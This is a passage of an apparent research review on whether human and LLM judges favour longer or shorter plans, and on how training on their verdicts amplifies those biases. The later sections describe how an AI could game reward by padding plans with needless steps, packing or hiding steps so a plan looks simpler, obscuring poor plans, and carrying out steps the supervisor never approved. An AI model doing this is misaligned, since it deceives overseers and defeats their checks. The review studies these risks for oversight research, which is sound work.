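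Georgalos and Nabil also list studies in which people sought complexity, or sought it as often as they avoided it. The noisy-evaluation model offers one way to reconcile these results. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) presents evidence for a similar account. Enke and Shubatt paid people for identifying which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, across 2,220 problems, and used the error rates to build an index of how hard a problem is. They applied the index to about one million choices in 11,000 other problems. The share of choices for the lottery with the lower expected value rose by 35 to 39 percentage points from the easiest problems to the hardest, and so did the share of inconsistent answers to repeated questions.

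Enke and Shubatt concluded that complexity mainly makes choices noisier, and that a systematic dislike of complex lotteries matters much less. When a complicated lottery is worth more than a sure payment, noise pushes the share of people who choose it down towards 50%, as if they disliked complexity. When the lottery is worth less, noise pushes that share up towards 50%, as if they liked complexity. An experiment in which the complicated option is usually the better one will therefore appear to show an aversion to complexity even if nobody has one.

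Noise of this kind moves choices towards an even split but not beyond it, so most judges in a large group would still pick the better option. In the noisy-evaluation model, however, the pull towards the prior expectation can make most judges pick the worse one. It therefore matters for oversight whether people only guess more when options are complicated or also misjudge their value in a consistent direction.

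Enke and Shubatt found that the best predictor of errors in choosing between two lotteries was how differently the lotteries distributed their payoffs, beyond any difference in average value. Two plans that reach a goal by unrelated routes may be similarly hard to compare, because the judge cannot match them step by step.

### Complicated payments without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, measured how people value complicated options that involve no risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. The lottery version of this set paid the contents of one box that a computer opened at random. Another version, called a deterministic mirror, paid the average of all the boxes, $22.50, for certain. To value a set, people went down a list and chose on each line between the boxes and a sure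 payment, which rose by $1 per line. The line where they switched to the sure payment showed what the boxes were worth to them. Because a mirror always pays the average, valuing it far from that amount is a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. With lotteries, they showed the well-known pattern of overvaluing small chances of winning and undervaluing large ones, and doing the reverse with losses. The pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong. People whose valuations of lotteries were far from the average payoff tended to value mirrors the same way, with a correlation of 0.68.

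The results for mirrors match the noisy-evaluation model's prediction if the prior expectation is in the middle of the scale. Compared with a plain sum of money, people undervalued a complicated payment of $22.50 and overvalued one of $2.50. Oprea also tried an easier version with 4 boxes instead of 100, which made little difference. He suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly, not the arithmetic. If so, shortening a plan would not help a judge who never starts to work out what the plan would do. When 113 students did the experiment at five times the stakes, the patterns persisted but were somewhat weaker for mirrors than for lotteries.

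Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, blamed a confusing design. Before the experiment, 75% of participants made at least one error on questions about how the boxes paid out. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their true worth and lotteries in the usual way.

Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants had at some point valued a prospect above a strictly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also pointed out that people who answer at random land near the middle of the scale on average, and so overvalue the $2.50 payment and undervalue the $22.50 one. His co-author George Wu ran an experiment with either-or choices, where random answers cannot create the pattern.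 People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depended on using the median and on dropping everyone who had made even one error on the questions about the rules. Among people with no errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the true value in the predicted direction in every task, and about three quarters of individual valuation mistakes were in that direction. He had written the questions to teach the rules, correcting people after each wrong answer, and errors about how mirrors paid out fell by more than half from the first question to the last. He sees the errors mostly as a sign of low effort. Simonsohn defended the use of the median in *"Complexity" 2* (2025).

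The mean and the median are compatible here, because the typical careful participant valued mirrors correctly while a sizeable minority made mistakes that mostly pulled their valuations towards the middle. The dispute matters a great deal for theories of risk but less for oversight, because both sides found that people who made more errors on the questions also gave valuations further from the true value. Evaluators who work through long lists of comparisons may resemble these error-prone participants more than the careful ones, though nobody has tested this. However, if the instructions caused most of the confusion, the experiment is only weak evidence that complicated options are themselves hard to value.

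### Occam's razor in human judgement

Occam's razor is the principle that the simpler of two explanations is preferable when both fit the facts equally well. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured how closely people follow it. Their preregistered experiments involved 202 people in four groups. In each round, a participant saw two shapes and ten dots scattered around a hidden point, and had to decide which shape contained that point.

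For one group, the shapes were a single point and a line. The line is the more complex explanation because the flower could be anywhere along it. When the dots are centred halfway between the two shapes, the point and the nearest spot on the line fit them equally well, but the rest of the line fits worse, so the line as a whole is the less likely source. If the line is one unit long and one unit away from the point, and the dots have a standard deviation of one unit, the probability that the point is the source is about 59%, so a judge who favours the simpler shape here is reasoning correctly.

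Piasini and colleagues scored people's sensitivity to complexity on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means giving it the ideal weight. People choosing between a point and a line scored 4.66 on average, so they gave simplicity far more than the ideal weight. The other groups compared shapes that differed in features such as length and curvature, and their average scores were 2.21, 1.12 and 0.23, with the lowest for length. In the point-and-line group, people whose sensitivity was further from the ideal were less accurate (a correlation of −0.69).

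The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that people may give more weight to features that are easy to assess, such as whether a shape is a point or a line. If this applies to plans, evaluators would probably give too much weight to the number of steps, because steps are easy to count but working out whether a step would succeed takes effort.

In a further experiment, 201 new participants judged only which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. Complexity was now irrelevant, but people favoured simpler shapes to a similar extent, with a sensitivity of 2.29 for the point and line. Artificial neural networks trained on this task learned to ignore complexity almost completely. Simplicity influenced people even though they had been told exactly what to judge, which gives some reason to doubt that telling evaluators to ignore a plan's length would be enough to prevent a similar bias.

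A reviewer of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* in *eLife* questioned whether sensitivity to these quantities means that people prefer simpler shapes, and noted that the experiments used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that a preference is meaningful only when both shapes fit the dots equally well, and that participants chose the simpler shape more often in such cases. This answers the reviewer's doubt about preference in the dots-and-shapes task, but it does not establish that people like simple things, because participants were asked which shape was the true source, not which one they would rather have. Evaluators of plans predict whether a plan would work, but they may also find a short plan more pleasant to read.

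Causal explanations are a little closer to plans than dots are. Tania Lombrozo's 2007 study examined choices between explanations with one cause and explanations with two. Piasini and colleagues cite it among studies in which people's preference for simple explanations weakened when they had more evidence about probabilities. One proposed reason is that people start by assuming that simple explanations are more likely.

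The stronger that initial assumption, the more evidence it takes to change someone's mind. In a hypothetical example, a patient has two symptoms, and either one disease caused both or two diseases caused one each. A doctor who starts out thinking the single disease is four times as likely will switch only when the evidence favours two diseases by more than four to one. Demanding that much evidence is sound only if single diseases really are the cause four times as often.

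Marking down an option for each added part is riskier with plans than with explanations. Adding a cause to an explanation can only make it less probable, because more things have to be true, but adding a step to a plan can make success more likely, as when a clinic copies its records before deleting the old database. A judge who treats each extra step like an extra cause will undervalue the steps that protect against failure.

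Researchers could roughly test the noisy-evaluation model with the Planorama data. If the model is right, evaluators should vote for the plan with more steps less often when both plans in a pair work well and more often when both work badly. The published regressions pool good and bad pairs, so they would not show such a reversal. If evaluators favor the plan with fewer steps in both cases, the more likely causes would be caution or a plain dislike of long plans.

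## When people favour the longer or more elaborate option

In Planorama, plans received fewer votes with each extra step. In other experiments, people favoured the more elaborate option, judging a detailed forecast more probable than a vague one and rating explanations with more causes as better. Most of this evidence concerns forecasts, explanations, decision rules or consumer products, so it applies to plans only by analogy, but it is strong enough to rule out a general preference for simplicity.

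### Detail that makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and that the added detail made the description more like Linda.

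Experts made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982 the two researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the two together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

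The invasion raised the estimate because it supplied a reason for the break. In another problem, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age was that of a second, unrelated man. Plans contain many such links, since each step prepares for the next. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who judge by imagining a scenario will favour an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

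The conjunction fallacy strictly applies only when one option includes the other, which is rarely true of two rival plans. A judge who prefers a detailed plan to a vague one may be right, because a vague plan can hide the lack of a workable method. The mistake is becoming more confident that everything will go as described just because the plan has more detail.

This mistake is serious for long plans because the risk of failure compounds with each step. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each of which works 95% of the time once the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then works about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time will find each one safe, yet the plan fails two times in five. A three-step plan whose steps each work only 90% of the time succeeds more often, about 73% of the time (0.9³). Anyone who rates the two plans by how safe a typical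 step looks will pick the worse one. The ten-step plan would match the three-step plan only if each of its steps worked about 97% of the time.

This calculation assumes that nothing catches a failure. If the ten-step plan had checks that repaired half of all failures, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole plan about 78% of the time, more often than the three-step plan. Length alone therefore does not determine which plan is riskier.

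People seem to overestimate how likely combinations of events are. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* found that more than half of participants at least once gave a combined event a higher probability than its least likely part, and that the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combined probabilities. But the wording of the question matters a good deal. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the same error. Among students who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

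### Spelling out the possibilities

A related effect appears when a description lists the ways something could happen. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people can judge the same event more or less probable depending on how it is described. It predicts that "the move to the new database will fail because of lost records, a wrong format, an outage or something else" will seem more likely than "the move to the new database will fail", although the two mean the same. Tversky and Koehler called listing the possibilities in this way unpacking. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

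In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of international accounting firms estimated the likelihood of hypotheses about a client. They judged one hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was split into four that were together formally equivalent to it.

Adding a step that has to succeed lowers a plan's chances unless the step helps the others, whereas unpacking the plan, or describing it in more detail, does not change its true probability of success. If support theory holds for plans, the effect of unpacking on evaluators' judgments depends on which details the author spells out. Listing five ways to recover from trouble should make a plan look safer than only promising to recover, but listing five things that could go wrong should make it look more dangerous than leaving them out. A frank long plan could therefore lose to a short one that omits the risks.

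Wisniewski and his co-authors found that unpacking lowered judged probability when the listed cases were atypical. Even when unpacking raises an estimate, it may not change a decision. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of a journey's carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on their willingness to switch from flying to taking the train.

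### Explanations with more causes

In Lombrozo's 2007 study, people needed strong evidence before they accepted two causes in place of one, but the study used invented diseases and didn't explain how those diseases worked. *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, by Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, reports five experiments on explanations that do include mechanisms, meaning how a cause produces its effect. People then cared less about keeping the number of causes low. The researchers suggest that an explanation with more causes leaves room for more mechanisms and so gives readers a greater sense of understanding.

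In an earlier experiment, the same group wrote two answers to each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. The two answers relied on different causes, and a third answer joined them. Each of 90 people rated one answer to every question, and 75 of them gave the joined answers higher ratings on average. The joined answer never scored worse than either of its parts, even when it contained more causes than people had earlier said a good answer needed.

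The researchers think people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, a commentary from the Psychonomic Society, suggests more simply that people have learned that events of this sort usually have several causes. The difference matters for oversight because a preference learned from experience may be sound, whereas an author can create a feeling of inevitability by adding material. One answer in the experiment attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly. The researchers suspect that readers often assume the stated causes are true.

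A good explanation has to be probable before anyone looks at the facts, and it has to fit the facts. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) propose that people have both preferences because they take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts.

In their first study, one invented disease could cause both of an elf's symptoms, and two other diseases could cause one symptom each. Some participants judged whether they were more likely to meet an elf with the single disease or one with the other two. They favoured the single disease, averaging −2.19 on a scale from −5 (certainly the simple case) to 5 (certainly the complex one). Other participants judged which of the two elves was more likely to develop both symptoms, and they favoured the elf with two diseases, averaging +1.41.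 Nothing in the descriptions justified that preference. If every disease causes each of its symptoms independently and with the same probability, both elves are equally likely to develop both symptoms.

When people had to weigh everything and choose an explanation, they still preferred the simple one. This preference was strongest (−3.81) when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and weaker (−3.00 to −2.48) when they did so often but not always. It was also weaker for social questions, such as why a volleyball team works well together, than for physical ones. Lim's (2018) doctoral dissertation presents five studies supporting the idea that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations for complex ones.

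The account of Johnson and colleagues suggests that a judge's choice between plans could depend on the question asked. "Will all of this go as written?" resembles the question about how common the two elves are, and should favour the short plan. "Would these steps be enough to reach the goal?" resembles the question about symptoms, and should favour the long one. The researchers did not test this prediction.

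The closest evidence comes from seven experiments by Sehl, Friedman and Denison with 2,820 participants, as summarised in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. People compared simple and complex methods, either as explanations of an outcome or as ways to bring it about. In both cases, they preferred the simple method when they knew nothing about how reliable the methods were. Once they had statistics on reliability or on how common the causes were, the preference often shrank and reversed. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the researchers think that people prefer simplicity because they want to reach goals efficiently. Much of the preference may therefore depend on people not having this information, which evaluators of AI plans usually lack too.

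### Longer rules that sounded more plausible

Machine-learning researchers have long assumed that people find short decision rules easier to accept. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this with rules that algorithms extracted from data. One short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The longer alternative listed four properties: a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

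Crowd workers judged which rule was more plausible in each of 158 such pairs. The rules in a pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases and were right about equally often, so length was little guide to accuracy. The researchers chose topics that workers could understand but could not check from their own knowledge, so the workers were in roughly the same position as an evaluator judging a plan outside their field.

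| Topic of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility | Same, after a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | not reported |

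Workers preferred longer rules in two of the four topics and shorter rules in none. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it is based on only ten pairs, so a few striking rules could have produced it.

The last column comes from a second experiment. Some people read "and" in a rule as they do in "friends and colleagues", which can mean everyone who is either one. On that reading, an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added test questions that workers could pass only if they understood that every condition must hold. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. But the questions also screened out many more workers, raising failure rates from 11% and 13% to 31% and 44%. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so removing people who misread "and" is only one possible cause of the change.

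A third experiment, with the film rules, told workers how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. Workers rated more accurate rules as more plausible (a correlation of 0.24), but their ratings had no detectable relation to the number of films, even though 518 correct predictions out of 995 are much stronger evidence of a rule's accuracy than 29 out of 55.

Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the topic was employment, which they probably knew about, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses, which they probably did not. In another study, medical experts rejected a computer's diagnostic rules as too short.

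### Inventing a plan and judging one

People asked to improve something tend to add to it. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz (2021) asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block. Each added brick cost ten cents out of a one-dollar bonus, and the best solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat on the layer below. Only 41% of participants removed it, compared with 61% of those who were told that removing pieces was free.

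If people simply disliked taking things away, a reminder should not have helped so much. The researchers conclude that people often don't think of subtracting. This matters more for someone writing a plan than for someone choosing between two, because the judge can already see the shorter one. The same person might write a twelve-step plan and then prefer a rival plan with seven steps. In the study by He and colleagues, participants were shown an AI agent's steps and deleted more than they added. The habit of adding is therefore not evidence that judges prefer long plans, but it could still affect oversight, since reviewers who suggest improvements may mostly ask for additions.

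Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005), in *Feature Fatigue*, found that people choosing among versions of an electronic product mostly picked the one with the most features. After using the products, people gave more weight to ease of use and were more satisfied with simpler versions. Before use, people see what a feature lets the product do, but once they use the product they also notice the effort the feature adds.

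### What seems to decide the direction

Evidence about reliability is the best-supported condition, because Sehl, Friedman and Denison varied it and saw preferences reverse. The four conditions below matter at least as much for oversight, but researchers have tested them less directly and have never varied them while comparing long and short plans.

Whether people favour the more elaborate plan may depend on whether they must carry it out. The product studies support this for consumer goods, where using a product changed what people wanted. In Planorama, everyone who compared plans expected to follow one under time pressure, and they disliked extra steps. Supervisors of an AI agent are more like buyers who will never use the product, so they may see extra steps as extra capability. This is conjecture, and the comparison is imperfect because the buyers in the studies expected to use what they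 chose.

Some experiments outside planning suggest that people's reaction to added parts depends on whether those parts look like support or extra work. Breaking the link between age and heart attacks halved how often people judged the two together to be more likely than one alone. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, the psychologists Pacer and Lombrozo argue that people penalise an explanation for the causes it leaves unexplained, not for its total number of causes. People might likewise penalise a plan little for a step with an obvious purpose. In Planorama, a redundant instruction to round a result may have put every user off a correct plan, though that is a single case.

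How closely a judge reads the detail may also matter. A glance at a long plan suggests effort and thoroughness, while a close reading shows the work and the weak points. The preference for longer rules faded after the check on "and", which fits this idea, but no experiment described here measured how closely people read. The noisy-evaluation model implies that a judge who learns little from a long plan will judge it mostly by what they expect of long plans in general.

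Time is the least understood of the four. Under a short deadline, each extra line takes up a larger share of the available time, which should favour the short plan. A short deadline also encourages judges to skim, which should favour the plan that looks thorough. Planorama's three-minute limit applied to carrying out a plan, not to comparing two. Fürnkranz and colleagues set only a minimum time, removing workers who finished a page in under three minutes. Neither study can therefore show which effect is stronger.

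## How AI judges treat long plans, and what training on verdicts does

Most of the evidence so far concerns people, but models now give many of the verdicts that shape AI training. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people often disagree. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turned first to automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference text, and then to LLM judges, which follow written instructions and can compare open-ended answers. Developers use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models, filter synthetic training data and provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

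A reward model learns from past verdicts, so it can pick up and exaggerate the evaluators' biases. If people often chose the longer of two answers because it was more complete, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. An LLM judge instead follows the instructions in its prompt, and habits from its own training affect how it applies them.

Some reasons people might favour simple plans do not apply to models. A model does not get bored halfway through a twenty-step plan, and it does not expect to carry the plan out under a deadline, as the Planorama participants did. In that experiment, the models leaned towards trivia plans with more steps, while people leaned towards fewer. But a model that reads only text, like a person at a desk, cannot see what would happen if someone followed the plan. You et al. point out that such judges cannot check files, databases or live web pages, and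 may mark down a valid approach only because it is unfamiliar to them. Some newer judges can run code or look things up before they decide, with uneven gains in accuracy.

### When the worse answer is the more elaborate one

Researchers have known about verbosity bias in LLM judges since at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues documented it and found that the order of the answers also sways judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much elaborate writing still misleads judges. It compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, with sixteen other judges.

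Three of the judges were tested on 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers while keeping their content fixed. When both answers had the same style, JEV picked the right one 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, its accuracy fell to 76.6%. The accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive OpenAI model from 2026, fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The third judge, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, was right on only 70.6% of the pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, although it had scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of ordinary comparisons (94.0% against 92.5%). A judge can therefore have a good average score and still strongly favor elaborate writing.

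JEV's results on chat questions show the same preference for elaborate answers. JEV was 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra when the better answer was the more elaborate one, but 9.1 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. In code and maths, JEV was more than 20 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate.

Li and colleagues argue that length itself is not the cause. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, the longer answer was better in half of the pairs with unequal lengths, and JEV chose the longer one 46% of the time. JEV also trailed GPT-6 Astra by 19 points on pairs of roughly equal length. On RM-Bench, it was probably misled by the detailed style of the longer answers. This suggests looking at a plan's headings, explanations and other signs of care as well as its number of steps.

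JEV did about as well as GPT-6 Astra when it could read the verdict directly from the text, such as when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It did worse when it had to work the verdict out, scoring 68.4% on logic puzzles compared with GPT-6 Astra's 95.9%. A judge usually has to work out whether a plan would succeed, so a weaker judge might rely on appearances more with plans than with chat answers. This matters in practice because JEV was much cheaper, at about four cents per thousand judgments compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

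### Judging whole records of an agent's work

The closest test of AI judges on long plans is Plan-RewardBench, from April 2026. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. The judge has to pick the better of two trajectories that tackle the same request with the same tools. Trajectories average 10.6 turns and range from 2 to 64. Some tasks involve complex planning, and others test whether the agent recovers from errors, refuses harmful requests or recognises that no tool is needed.

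The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, was right on 70.0% of pairs, averaged over the task types. On the hardest planning tasks, which averaged 21 turns, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 45.8%. There were only 73 such pairs, so the score is not clearly different from guessing. All of these judges are older than today's best models, which may do better.

| Turns in the trajectory | Accuracy of LLM judges | Accuracy of reward models |
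|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Accuracy did not fall steadily as trajectories got longer. The shortest ones were hard partly because many came from tasks that needed no tool, where judges made a different kind of mistake. Beyond 30 turns, the reward models' accuracy was close to chance, while the LLM judges largely kept their accuracy.

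Measuring length in tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of turns changed the ranking. Once the input passed about 32,000 tokens, LLM judges fell below 50%, while reward models declined more gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLM judges do worse because they read both trajectories at once, whereas most reward models score each one separately. The drop below 50% is probably based on few cases, since the longest single trajectory had fewer than 30,000 tokens and the average was far shorter.

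These figures cannot show whether judges favour long or short plans, because Wang and colleagues paired trajectories of similar length so that a judge could not succeed by picking the shorter or the longer one. In the harder single-request planning tasks, for example, the better trajectory averaged 4,340 tokens and the worse one 4,355. Errors on long pairs therefore give some indication of how much judges learn from long material, which is λ in the noisy-evaluation model.

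The judges' mistakes suggest that they favour extra steps. When a request needed no tool, judges often marked down a direct answer and favoured an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. Wang and colleagues call this an "effort bias" and warn that agents could exploit it by padding their work. Judges also tended to give credit for any retry after an error, even when the agent repeated the call that had just failed. Wang and colleagues do not say how common these mistakes were, but the pattern is consistent with the models' preference for extra steps in Planorama's trivia questions.

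AI models labelled mistakes using a rubric that penalised needless calls. Two people then compared a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well with each other. This suggests that the rubric is usable, but it does not establish how often the labels match human judgement.

### Models that score each step

Some reward models score a solution one step at a time, and the rule chosen for combining those scores can by itself create a preference for short or long solutions. Suppose a model correctly scores every step of the two earlier plans, one with ten steps that each had a 95% chance of working and one with three steps that each had a 90% chance.

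| Rule for combining step scores | Ten steps at 0.95 | Three steps at 0.90 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.60 | 0.73 | Short plan |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 | Long plan |
| Take the lowest | 0.95 | 0.90 | Long plan |
| Add | 9.5 | 2.7 | Long plan |

Only multiplying the step scores gives the plan's real chance of success, assuming no failed step is later repaired. Taking the lowest score also tends to count against long plans when scores vary, because each added step is another chance of a low score.

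A model can also exploit the rules in different ways. Averaging encourages padding, since adding three trivial steps that score 1.0 raises the short plan's average from 0.90 to 0.95. Those steps leave the product unchanged, but a model can raise the product by merging steps. If it combines two of the short plan's three steps into one that still scores 0.90, the product rises from 0.73 to 0.81, though the agent has just as much to do.

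### Choosing between research proposals

AI safety research proposals are closer to the plans that scalable oversight must handle, because nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

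Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others matched them between 41% and 59% of the time, and none did clearly better than guessing.

The human standard is itself unreliable. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, and 17% of the disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal. A single researcher labeled 38 of the 92 pairs. The researchers had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and thought the models, which used few tokens, had not had a proper chance either.

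Baig and colleagues did not analyse whether the models' errors varied with proposal length or complexity. They had compressed every proposal to about 200 to 250 words, so length could explain little, but proposals of similar length can still differ in how many parts they have. They found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

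One analysis by Baig and colleagues comes close to testing a preference for simplicity. They asked five models which proposal in each pair a two-person team would be more likely to finish within a four-month programme. Both the models and the researchers tended to prefer the project judged less likely to be finished, with correlations of −0.28 to −0.44 for the models and −0.29 to −0.42 for the researchers. The instructions may have contributed, because they said that a proposal need not fit the time available and that others would adjust its scope later.

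One researcher defended a proposal as the simplest and most basic first step, but her discussion partner thought it lacked novelty. Their rankings stayed essentially the same after they discussed it.

Models may be good at planning research despite their low scores on TASTE. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of agreement with experts. Models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, saw the outcomes and decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The models in that test learned from each experiment, whereas most evaluators of plans have to decide before anyone has tried anything.

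### How training turns a small bias into a large one

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in a tool-use test four times and let a judge pick one attempt. Picking at random gave a score of 49.3, and always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have given 61.5. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, which had been right on 70% of the benchmark's pairs, the score was 55.1. A judge that had scored at chance level on those pairs gave no improvement.

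Systematic errors behave differently. Suppose that people choose between plans according to the choice formula, with the weights used earlier (0.1 per quality point and a penalty of 0.3 per step). A reward model that learns to predict their choices will arrive at

reward = 0.1 × quality − 0.3 × steps

because differences in this score predict exactly how often they choose one plan over another. Collecting more verdicts makes the estimate more precise and leaves the penalty in place. Now suppose that a model can answer a request with any of three plans.

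| Plan | Quality | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 2 | 6.0 − 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Medium | 68 | 5 | 6.8 − 1.5 = 5.3 |
| Long | 80 | 9 | 8.0 − 2.7 = 5.3 |

The worst plan gets the highest reward. Each step lowers a plan's reward by the equivalent of 3 quality points, so the long plan, which has seven more steps than the short one, would have to be 21 points better to get the same reward, but it is only 20 points better.

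The judges themselves are almost evenly split. Someone who compares the short plan with the long one picks the short one about 52% of the time. Training does not preserve that split, because it keeps raising the probability of whatever scores highest. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With such a penalty, the probability of each plan after training is proportional to

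original probability × e^(reward/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. A small τ lets training push harder. If the model starts out equally likely to write each plan, the results are as follows.

| Training | Share of short plans | Average quality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 69.3 | 5.33 |
| Light (τ = 1) | 36% | 69.0 | 5.34 |
| Moderate (τ = 0.1) | 58% | 65.9 | 5.36 |
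| Heavy (τ = 0.02) | 99% | 60.2 | 5.40 |

The average reward rises throughout while the average quality falls, so a developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well. The numbers are illustrative, and noise in a real reward model could hide or reverse a reward difference of 0.1. But noise varies from plan to plan, while a penalty on steps pushes in the same direction across thousands of requests.

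Judges that like extra steps cause the opposite problem. With a bonus of 0.3 per step instead of a penalty, the long plan would win with a reward of 10.7, which happens to be the right result. But a model could add fourteen useless steps to the short plan, giving it sixteen steps and a reward of 10.8. If people penalise steps and an LLM judge favours them, as in Planorama's trivia questions, the choice of judge may determine whether training produces plans that are too thin or plans full of filler.

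### Plans that only look simple

A penalty on steps applies only to the steps the judge can see, so a model can earn a higher reward by making a plan look simpler than it is. If it writes the nine-step plan as three steps of three actions each, the reward rises from 5.3 to 7.1 (8.0 − 0.9), although the agent does the same work. Packing the steps helps in this example because the best plan now wins.

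The burden falls on whoever has to check the plan, as with the clinic's conversion script and the merged transactions that people trusted in He and colleagues' study.

Packing may also help bad plans more than good ones. In the noisy-evaluation model, if packing makes a plan so hard to assess that λ falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the rating of a plan worth 20 points rises from 23 to 41, while the rating of a plan worth 75 falls from 72.5 to 57.5. An AI with a poor plan therefore gains from making it obscure, and an AI with a good plan gains from spelling it out, unless the penalty on steps outweighs the higher rating.

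Leaving steps out of the written plan has a similar effect on the reward. If the agent carries out the missing steps anyway, it might take nine actions when the supervisor approved only four. If the agent skips them, the quality of the work drops, and the supervisor may not notice until much later, for example when a clinic finds that nobody kept a copy of the old records.

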